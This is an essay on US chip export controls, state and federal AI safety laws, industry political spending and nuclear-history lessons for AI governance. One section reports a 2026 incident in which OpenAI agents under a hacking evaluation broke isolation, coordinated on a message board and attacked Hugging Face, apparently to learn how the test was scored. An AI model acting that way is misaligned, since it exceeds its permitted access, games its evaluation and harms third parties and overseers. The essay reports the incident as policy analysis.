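Congress had been considering tighter controls for some time, and Nvidia had been effective at blocking them. In 2025, with White House support, the company got the Gain AI Act removed from the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Congress usually attaches such measures to the defence bill because it has passed one every year for more than half a century. Party leaders and committee chairs settle the final text in private, so they can also drop a measure with little public notice.

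The same contest began again in July 2026, when legislators were putting three chip measures into the new defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that by the end of September both companies were lobbying the administration to remove or weaken the measures.

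The US government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, of helping China get chips it was not allowed to buy. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Congress reacted quickly. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that there was "a developing consensus" for limiting chip exports to China. Legislators also criticised Lutnick because the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three measures needed, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang.

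At the hearing, Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia itself had obeyed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill the year before and that Huang now said he supported it.

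The scandal was an odd focusing event because it had no victims and little to do with what the chips can do. Whether China should have Blackwell chips does not depend on whom Nvidia's chief executive was seeing. The suspicions about Megaspeed are more relevant because they concern how easily restricted chips reach China and whether sellers try hard enough to prevent it. The three measures had been in the draft since July, so the scandal did not produce them. It mainly made it embarrassing to remove them, as Congress had done with the Gain AI Act. The thalidomide disaster had similarly rescued Kefauver's drug bill in 1962.

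### What the four bills would do

| Bill | Main provisions | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | In the House's final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Tells the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced AI chips sent abroad | In the House's final defence bill |
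| Match Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China, and gives allies 150 days to adopt matching controls | In the House's final defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting data centres abroad to use Nvidia chips | Not one of the three, though the Overwatch Act has some language on the subject |

None of these was law by 9 December. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported that the House could vote on the bill that week. The two chambers had released separate versions, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* describes differences they still had to settle. The Business Times expected Congress to pass the chip controls within days.

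The AI Overwatch Act would write into law the ban on Blackwell sales, which the president can now lift at will. But chips age quickly, and after 18 months Blackwell will be an old design. The act would also let Congress block other licences, but this power may be weak. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales since the 1970s and has never stopped a sale with it, mainly because a president who wants the sale can veto the resolution against it.

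The Chip Security Act deals with a problem that Huang described at the hearing. According to ANI's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026), he said that Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which combine them with other companies' parts and sell the finished machines to data centres and cloud providers, so a chip changes hands several times after Nvidia has been paid.

Tracking a chip can be fairly simple. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The check could show that a chip in Singapore was not in Beijing, but not who was using it.

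Nvidia has warned against building "backdoors" or "kill switches" into chips, and the weak encryption of the 1990s is a good reason to take such warnings seriously. But a chip can report its position without letting anyone read its data or switch it off. Nvidia has since undercut its own objection by announcing, days before the hearing, that foreign customers who rent out computing power would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

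The Match Act is aimed mostly at two foreign companies, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. An earlier version of the bill would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines there. The negotiated version would require American permission instead, which may allow much of the work to continue. The bill raises an issue similar to the Siberian pipeline dispute, in which European governments told their companies to ignore an American ban. Allied governments have more reason to cooperate this time, since the Netherlands and Japan already restrict some of the same equipment, but they may still resent a deadline set in Washington.

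### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a study for the think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 would be enough to train a good model if one company had them all. But the range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor problem or has defeated the policy, and Huang's admission does not narrow it. The number of prosecutions is no better as a measure, because a rise could mean more smuggling or better enforcement.

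Renting computing power abroad is easier than smuggling chips and has mostly been legal. Export controls apply to goods and technology that cross a border, and a Chinese company that trains a model in a data centre in another country moves no chips. Reuters reports that after the allegations Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia-powered capacity abroad because they feared that Washington would soon restrict it. They would have had little reason to do so if they could get enough computing power at home, which is a sign that the controls are having an effect.

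One argument for letting Chinese customers rent chips outside China is that the provider can see roughly how much computing they use and can cut off their access, whereas a chip that has reached China is permanently beyond such control. Renting also means that customers pay a company outside China and stay used to American technology, which Nvidia says it wants. However, a customer can download a model trained on rented chips and keep it after losing access to them.

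### What the computing gap shows

Both Chinese and American sources have described a chip shortage in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending his own department's controls, but Liang had no such reason to say they were hurting his company.

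The two statements are good evidence that China is short of advanced chips. They do not show how much computing power Chinese companies have in total, because Kessler's figure leaves out imported, smuggled and rented chips. They also do not show how much of the shortage the controls caused. Chinese factories were behind Taiwan's before 2022 and would probably still be behind without any American rules. But without the controls, Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's best chips for their largest sites, and they would very likely be much less short of computing power.

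Chinese AI models have nevertheless stayed close behind American ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier.

Opponents of the controls can cite the small gap between Chinese and American models as proof that the controls have failed, but the gap doesn't show where China would be if it could buy chips freely. Without controls, Chinese companies might have drawn level or taken the lead. The size of the gap also depends on the test used, and it leaves out the stronger models that American laboratories have not released and the number of users or AI agents each side has the chips to serve. A country with few chips may build an excellent model but be unable to run many copies of it.

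Four months is still a surprisingly short lag for a country with so few chips. Suppose better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two thirds every year. After four months, a follower would still need about 69 per cent of the computing power the leader had used. If it had only a tenth, better methods alone would take about two years to make up the difference. So Chinese developers probably also relied on something else, such as chips bought before the rules tightened, unusually good engineering, or other companies' models.

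American AI companies emphasise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It needs far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. Even if the accusations are true, they do not show how much distillation helped.

Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also wants strict chip controls. If distillation explains the short lag, those controls look more successful and Chinese engineers less impressive. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. The chip bills would not stop it, because a company needs only an account with an American AI company to copy its model's answers.

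## The fight over AI safety law, 2023 to 2026

Unlike chip controls, which restrict who can buy computing power, AI safety laws restrict what developers do with it. Some developers initially asked for such laws. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. But in August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California AI safety bill, even though the bill did not require licences.

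### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill targeted disasters that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. It required the developer of such a model to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, report serious incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut the model down. It also required companies that rented out large amounts of computing power to identify their customers, and it protected employees who reported dangers.

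Early versions of the bill let California's attorney general sue over a poor safety plan before anything had gone wrong. In July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if Wiener sharply limited this power and made other changes. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that its own safety policy had proved ambiguous the first time the company applied it. It wanted developers to write their own plans, and courts to consider the quality of a plan only after a catastrophe. The point about precautions was fair, but a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so the threat of damages deters it too little.

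Wiener gave way on much of this in August. According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by Calvin, who supported the bill, Wiener dropped a planned state agency for advanced models, the penalty of perjury for false statements, and a rule on uniform prices for computing power. He also limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* attributes this limit on lawsuits to Anthropic's request and describes it as greatly weakening the bill. Wiener kept the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days, and the checks on customers who rent computing power. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) viewed the amended bill more favorably but still disliked the state's remaining powers over audits.

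The amendments did not win over the other opponents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged a veto, and Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked Wiener for his changes but found "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design.

OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks because they have the experts, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any of the bill's provisions. OpenAI was right that federal agencies had the experts, but Congress had passed no safety rules for developers. The federal bills OpenAI endorsed would have supported a testing institute, research and education,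 but imposed no requirements on companies.

### Start-ups, open models and China

The most detailed case against the bill came from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers. It argued that the bill would entrench large companies, because they have "armies of lawyers" to deal with such rules and start-ups do not. Regulation often has this effect, as drug-safety requirements do. But SB 1047 exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on training a model and, after the August changes, anyone who spent less than $10 million on adapting somebody else's. A company that can spend $100 million on one model can also afford lawyers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill too, which they would have had little reason to do if they expected it to protect them from competition.

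Andreessen Horowitz also compared the limit of 10²⁶ operations to the computer export limits of the 1990s, which ordinary machines soon exceeded. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so a developer at a tenth of the limit would reach it in about 20 months. This is a good objection to a limit on computing power alone, but the $100 million condition largely resolved it, because a model would no longer be covered once it cost less than that to train.

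Open models were a harder problem. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safety features, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but developers would still have had to take reasonable care over what others might do with copies outside it. This would have burdened open models more than closed ones, but caution also matters most for models that cannot be recalled if they turn out to be dangerous.

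The firm also warned that Chinese companies were catching up and that developers would leave California. How much these warnings matter depends on how long compliance takes. Anthropic had applied its own similar policy to two product launches and called it a reasonable burden for companies of that size. Anthropic stood to gain from a law that resembled its existing practice, but OpenAI and Google had adopted comparable policies, which suggests that they could tolerate them.

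The complaint that the bill rested on speculative harms was strongest in 2024. Even Anthropic conceded that most existing systems could not cause a catastrophe, though it expected that to change soon. By April 2026 Anthropic was restricting the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of flaws in widely used software. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI safety laws, says this episode made the Trump administration much more concerned about advanced models. Legislators who wait for such evidence can write better rules, but the evidence may come from a disaster.

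### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used for anything risky. He also wanted more empirical evidence. His point about smaller models was a reason to extend the bill to them, but it did not show that the largest ones were safe. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that the bill mostly required developers to adopt, disclose and follow a safety policy.

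Newsom asked a group of experts for a report, which in June 2025 recommended more transparency, outside testing and whistleblower protections. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed this approach. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), an early version passed the state Senate 37 to 0. Newsom signed the final version in September 2025.

The table compares four state bills, using CSIS's analysis.

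| Provision | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Required | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Duties for companies renting out computing power | Yes | No | No | No |
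| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |

Wiener added compulsory audits to SB 53 in July 2025, but the final text omitted them. CSIS takes this as a sign that there was no clear agreement on outside audits, and adds that such duties are fragile when the industry opposes them. The bill also lost a clause requiring the attorney general to propose new rules if smaller developers became dangerous. That clause would have met Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047.

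SB 53 closely resembles part of what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. Developers write their own safety plans, the state punishes those that fail to publish a plan or misrepresent it, and the usual deadline for reporting safety incidents is 15 days. But SB 53 leaves out what Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, which was that a developer should share liability if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for the companies under the main rules, since those rules apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue.

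### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsor in the Assembly was Alex Bores, a former software engineer. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul's changes were final, the bill had lost its whistleblower protections, a clause on cheaper models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, and its compulsory audits, which had met "fierce opposition" according to CSIS. Legislators had probably added the clause on cheaper models because of DeepSeek, but other methods can also produce small, powerful models, so dropping it made some sense. Losing the whistleblower protections is harder to justify, since they place little burden on developers and outsiders seldom know what happens inside a laboratory.

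The industry fought compulsory audits harder than any other provision but did not defeat them everywhere. Illinois made them law in 2026.

### Europe postpones part of its law

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules for the most capable models, partly to protect young companies such as France's Mistral. The final law requires developers of these models to assess and reduce serious risks, and leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. The code calls for outside evaluators, but a developer doesn't need them if its model is similar to one already judged safe or if it cannot find qualified experts. Companies complained that even with these exceptions, the code went beyond the law. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped write the code, replied that companies should not be left to judge their own models.

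The rules that Europe postponed cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed moving the start of these rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The EU agreed to the delay in 2026. The companies had a good argument, because the technical standards they needed in order to comply were not ready. But people refused a job or a loan by these systems have to wait longer for protection. The duties for developers of the most capable models had already taken effect in August 2025.

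### Attempts to override the states

As states passed laws, the American AI industry's main goal became preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, summarises the industry's argument as a warning that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders then tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill but gave up in December, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports. That month Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of those states' federal funding.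 An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found six months later that states were increasingly regulating AI.

The White House also sent Congress a legislative plan in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the plan's claim that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate. The plan would have let states keep general laws against fraud and harm to children.

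Differences between state AI safety laws are a modest burden for the few developers the laws cover. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident in New York and usually 15 days in California, but CSIS found the same four basic duties in every law and bill it compared: write a safety plan, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. A company that follows the strictest version of each rule will therefore mostly comply everywhere. The 2025 proposals were unattractive mainly because they would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

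In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act. It would have set federal rules for the largest developers and overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Overriding state laws, known as preemption, was a concession to developers in return for accepting binding rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording could override all three state laws on advanced models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) confirmed that the draft would end California's requirement to publish summaries of training data, and argued that the requirement also burdened start-ups and open-source developers. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far but opposed passing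 it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan backed another bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. It includes independent audits, which California and New York had dropped, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

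The incident was an unusual focusing event. The culprit was obvious and had admitted what happened, but nobody was hurt and the direct victim was a company. It still weakened the argument that the danger of AI systems acting on their own was speculative. Andreessen Horowitz had also argued in 2024 that existing law already dealt with large cyberattacks, citing the federal computer crime statute. That statute targets people who break into computers on purpose, and it fits poorly when software does so without anyone ordering it to.

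By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Concern in Washington had been growing since the release of Mythos, so the break-in was probably only one reason for the bill.

Anthropic was circulating its own federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not have required model evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next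 Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting heavy regulation to keep smaller rivals out. The leaked bill is evidence against this, because a company with that plan would not ask for weak rules. The bill fits better with Anthropic's position in 2024, when it also tried to keep the government from acting before any harm occurred unless a catastrophe was imminent or a company had failed to publish or follow a safety plan.

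Two lawsuits put opposing pressures on developers. In one, filed in September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They argued that the companies' leaders had in effect formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Competition law forbids rivals to agree to produce less, but executives can make similar public statements without having agreed on anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for an exemption. The suit may still make companies more cautious about adopting limits together, which strengthens the case for having the government set them.

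On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the break-in. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state considers the break-in a foreseeable result of poor precautions.

### Money on both sides

The industry also tried to influence the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, which opposes state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

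Its main rival, Public First, supports stricter rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, and Amodei gave money to its super PACs. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its gift for election campaigns. Such a gift can still free other donations for campaigns.

OpenAI was also divided internally. Some employees donated to groups that favour regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after staff objected.

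Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, while Gage counts $72.3 million from AI-focused super PACs. Of that $72.3 million, $44.4 million came from groups that favour regulation and $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side.

The larger figure is money given, up to late September, to super PACs and to non-profit groups that need not name their donors. The smaller one is money that super PACs reported spending for or against federal candidates up to 6 November. Much of the donated money was never spent that way. Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million in the bank, and non-profits can spend their money on lobbying or public education. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes spending on state races, which the smaller figure excludes.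 Gage's total, however, includes money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors outside the AI industry.

In federal races, the groups that wanted more regulation reported spending about 60 per cent more than their opponents. The $180 million total includes gifts from Anthropic, so not all of it was given to oppose regulation. The $108 million gap between the two totals does not mean that money is missing.

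The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary for a New York City House seat in which Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran. The two main networks spent $21.3 million on it. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him, so Public First's side must have spent about $13 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, was no more sympathetic to Leading the Future and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

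### Did AI decide votes in November 2026?

Leading the Future entered three competitive races in the general election and lost all three. The most expensive was for a Senate seat in South Carolina. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Wiener won the San Francisco House seat that Pelosi was giving up. Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked candidates they linked to the AI industry, and all of those candidates lost.

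These results are weaker evidence about AI than they appear, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and most of the defeated targets were Republicans. Public First backed candidates of both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost, as would be expected if its money had made no difference. The Democratic wave cannot explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending on races had gone to contested general elections, so it had little chance of deciding them.

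In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined two issues, and a voter angry about a data centre and the electricity bill may have no opinion on AI safety plans. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, the clearest sign that AI influenced votes. Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) notes that AI was rarely the headline issue in congressional campaigns. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) also concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests.

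Politicians may still take the result as a warning. Before the election, candidates who supported AI regulation had to fear a wealthy super PAC. Afterwards, the industry's spending seemed much less of a threat to them, and accepting its money had become a risk.

### Federal law in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law that requires developers of advanced AI to make their models safe. The administration relies mostly on voluntary arrangements. Five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have agreed to let a government centre test models before release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models.

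The administration has also used older powers. On 12 June it issued an export control order that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. LawAI saw the order as a reason to pass a statute, arguing that such decisions need a transparent procedure with a clear legal basis. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a federal body, met for the first time and commissioned a report on the dangers of AI. It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a system for reporting incidents.

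The state laws remain in place. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but considers a federal standard possible now. The main disputes are likely to be over how much state law it would override and whether the government could stop a release before any harm occurs. Any bill will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

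## Which lessons carry over to AI

Politicians, executives and scholars often cite nuclear history when discussing AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the IAEA as an example. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) cited Eisenhower's 1953 speech to argue for federal AI rules. Such comparisons can suggest rules but cannot show that they would work for AI, because the older rules depended on features of uranium, drug trials or machine tools that AI may lack.

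### What scholars have drawn from the past

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and concluded that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts, shows which mistakes to avoid, and makes bold proposals respectable, since governments once seriously discussed handing over uranium mines to an international authority. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, use the borrowed concept of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" to suggest that no country would rush to build an overwhelmingly powerful AI if its rivals could sabotage the project. Toby Ord studied the wartime bomb project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its tight security, and warned that a laboratory close to building very powerful AI could not rely on secrecy to give it time for safety work.

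Hatz is right that even a poor match can teach something. But if we treat similarities as models and differences as warnings, every comparison will count as useful. Her selection of works also favours the analogy, because she included only those that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI.

The Baruch Plan is a single case, so Zaidi and Dafoe examine how officials reasoned rather than generalizing from the outcome. They found that proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. However, support for such proposals is fragile, and their supporters want different things. In late 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes pursued international control without involving some powerful, sceptical members of Congress, who then undermined him.

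Wasil and colleagues compared five international security arrangements and emphasised verification most. The contrast between chemical and biological weapons supports that emphasis. The chemical weapons inspectorate can send a team at 12 hours' notice, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff until defectors exposed it. But detecting a violation does not guarantee enforcement. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and Russian vetoes in the Security Council protected it.

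Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that the right way to govern AI depends on what AI turns out to be like. If dangerous AI requires substantial resources and equipment that governments can track, nuclear rules are a reasonable guide. If AI poses little danger, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the Internet. If AI is dangerous and cheap to build, he prefers the approach biologists took to genetic engineering and warns against repeating the encryption controls.

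AI now fits two of these descriptions. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, but anyone can download models that are only somewhat less capable. A rule designed for one group of models will miss much of the danger from the other.

The biologists' example also offers only limited encouragement for AI. In the 1970s they paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, for fear of creating microbes that might cause cancer. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on conditions for resuming the work, which then became part of American guidelines. The pause held, but the researchers were a small community with a narrow technical question. They could not reach similar agreement about editing human embryos, which raised harder ethical questions and involved more commercial interests. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced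 the first gene-edited babies. When an open letter proposed a pause in AI development in 2023, even many of its signatories ignored it, according to Vermeer.

### The case against a nuclear model

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argued that comparing AI to nuclear technology misleads policymakers. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. No ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. AI also becomes more useful by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to rely on existing regulators and on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

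The last difference makes an AI rule hard to draft. The NPT can ban nuclear explosives outright, but an AI rule has to set a threshold of computing power or ability, which may soon be out of date, as the computer export limits of the 1990s were. The point about ingredients is weaker, because it overstates how easily nuclear materials could be controlled. General Groves thought he could buy up the world's good uranium, but the Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949.

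Critics also disagree about how clear the line between peaceful and military nuclear work was. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, saw a hard line there but none for AI, since a system that helps design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, replied to such arguments that most nuclear crises were disputes about where the line lay. India's "peaceful" explosion and West Germany's nuclear sale to Brazil support her view. Governments had to negotiate the line, and they adopted the checks they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. AI's lack of an obvious line is therefore an obstacle that nuclear governance faced too.

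Another objection is that limiting who has powerful AI could make society less safe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such limits would leave a few companies supplying everyone. A flaw in one model could then affect every product built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows. They would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. For example, hospitals could repair their software faster, and companies that make DNA to order could screen customers' requests.

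*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts the gap between the best models and widely available ones at a few months at most. That is too short for controls to provide a lasting defence, but it would give hospitals and software makers some time to prepare. Controls and resilience therefore work better together than either would alone. In Wilson's terms, the costs and benefits of resilience are both widely spread, so it has few determined opponents but also few determined champions. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it needs many public bodies to cooperate, which the American government does badly. Resilience also helps less against a disaster from which society could not recover.

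### How AI differs from the older technologies

States built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies build nearly all advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. This difference weakens comparisons with 1946, but not with the later disputes, in which Siemens, Upjohn and IBM also defended private business interests. It may also affect the advice governments get. McNamara (2024) observed in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than scientists in government nuclear programmes were. Government scientists were not neutral either. Edward Teller, for example, defended nuclear tests that his laboratory depended on.

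A bigger difference is that copying an AI model leaves nothing missing. IAEA inspectors can compare the amount of uranium that entered a plant with the amount there now, and a shortfall is a warning. A single leak can also release a model for good, just as the encryption program PGP could not be recalled once it had spread abroad. A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model for many users, so governments keep some influence over how widely it is used.

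AI's many civil uses make a mistaken rule more harmful, since a rule that slows AI may also slow medical research or make ordinary software worse. They also make inspection harder. An inspector in a nuclear plant learns mostly about nuclear technology, yet West German companies still feared that inspections would lead to industrial espionage. An inspector with full access to a large data centre might learn the secrets of many companies, and perhaps of the armed forces.

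The military value of AI may also have no obvious limit. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas nobody has identified such a point for AI. Even with that limit, nuclear restraint came slowly, and by the 1980s the superpowers had built far more warheads than they needed to retaliate.

AI also changes much faster than treaties do. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and the NPT took effect 13 years after that. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds a year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 3,300 next year and about 120 after four years. A government can watch a few giant data centres but not every building that holds 120 chips. It could still watch the largest training runs, so controls might restrain the newest abilities for a while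 even as older ones spread.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Vermeer describes the "Collingridge dilemma", in which a technology is easiest to change when it is new and its dangers are hard to see, but expensive to change once the dangers are clear. The weak encryption keys left over from the 1990s are a small example.

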